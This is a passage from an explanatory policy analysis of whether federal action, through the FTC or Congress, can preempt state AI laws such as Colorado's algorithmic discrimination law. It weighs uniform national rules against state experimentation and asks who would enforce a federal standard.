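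This argument has a serious weakness, because a lender could comply with both governments by dropping an input to narrow a racial gap and prominently disclosing that it had done so. Nothing in Colorado's law is known to forbid such a disclosure. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could fall back on a looser test and argue that state laws are an obstacle to the purpose of Section 5, because they push developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. That would be a broad claim to base on a general ban on deception. A policy statement also does not bind courts, and the state attorneys general argue that only Congress or a court can decide that a state law is invalid. Jung (2026) reached a similar view of the commission's power in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, before the commission published the proposal.

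**Congress.** A federal statute would be the surest way to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration tried again with a legislative framework in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes the framework as part of the same effort as the Colorado case.

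### A single national rule

Supporters of a national rule argue that developers sell the same model everywhere and cannot sensibly build 50 versions. The strictest large state would in practice decide how companies train models for the whole country, even though people in other states cannot vote there. Compliance also costs small companies relatively more. Brett Shumate of the Justice Department adds that laws like Colorado's threaten national and economic security. But the size of the burden is uncertain. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no estimate of its rules' cost. Without such estimates, it is hard to show that 50 sets of rules would cost too much.

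Opponents reply that Congress has not written a national rule to replace the state ones. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office argues that states acted because Congress did not, and that their experiments have often become models for federal law. Colorado's record supports both sides. Its legislators passed a law that even the governor doubted, and companies spent two years preparing for duties that never took effect. But the state also corrected what it saw as a mistake without binding the other 49 states.

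A federal rule can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Title VII is mostly a floor. States may protect workers further, and large employers have operated under differing state laws for decades. Only a ceiling would give companies the uniformity they want. The case for a ceiling is strongest for training general-purpose models, because a developer does this once for all its customers. It is much weaker for an employer in Denver that uses a model to choose among local applicants, because that employer already follows Colorado's rules on wages, leave and discrimination.

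Who enforces a federal standard matters as much as what it requires. If Congress barred states from setting stricter rules and let only the FTC enforce the federal standard, the protection would depend on who ran the commission. In less than three years, the FTC went from punishing Rite Aid for neglecting false matches to warning companies about undisclosed corrections for bias. Wyden's and Markey's bills would reduce this dependence on the FTC by also letting state attorneys general enforce the standard.
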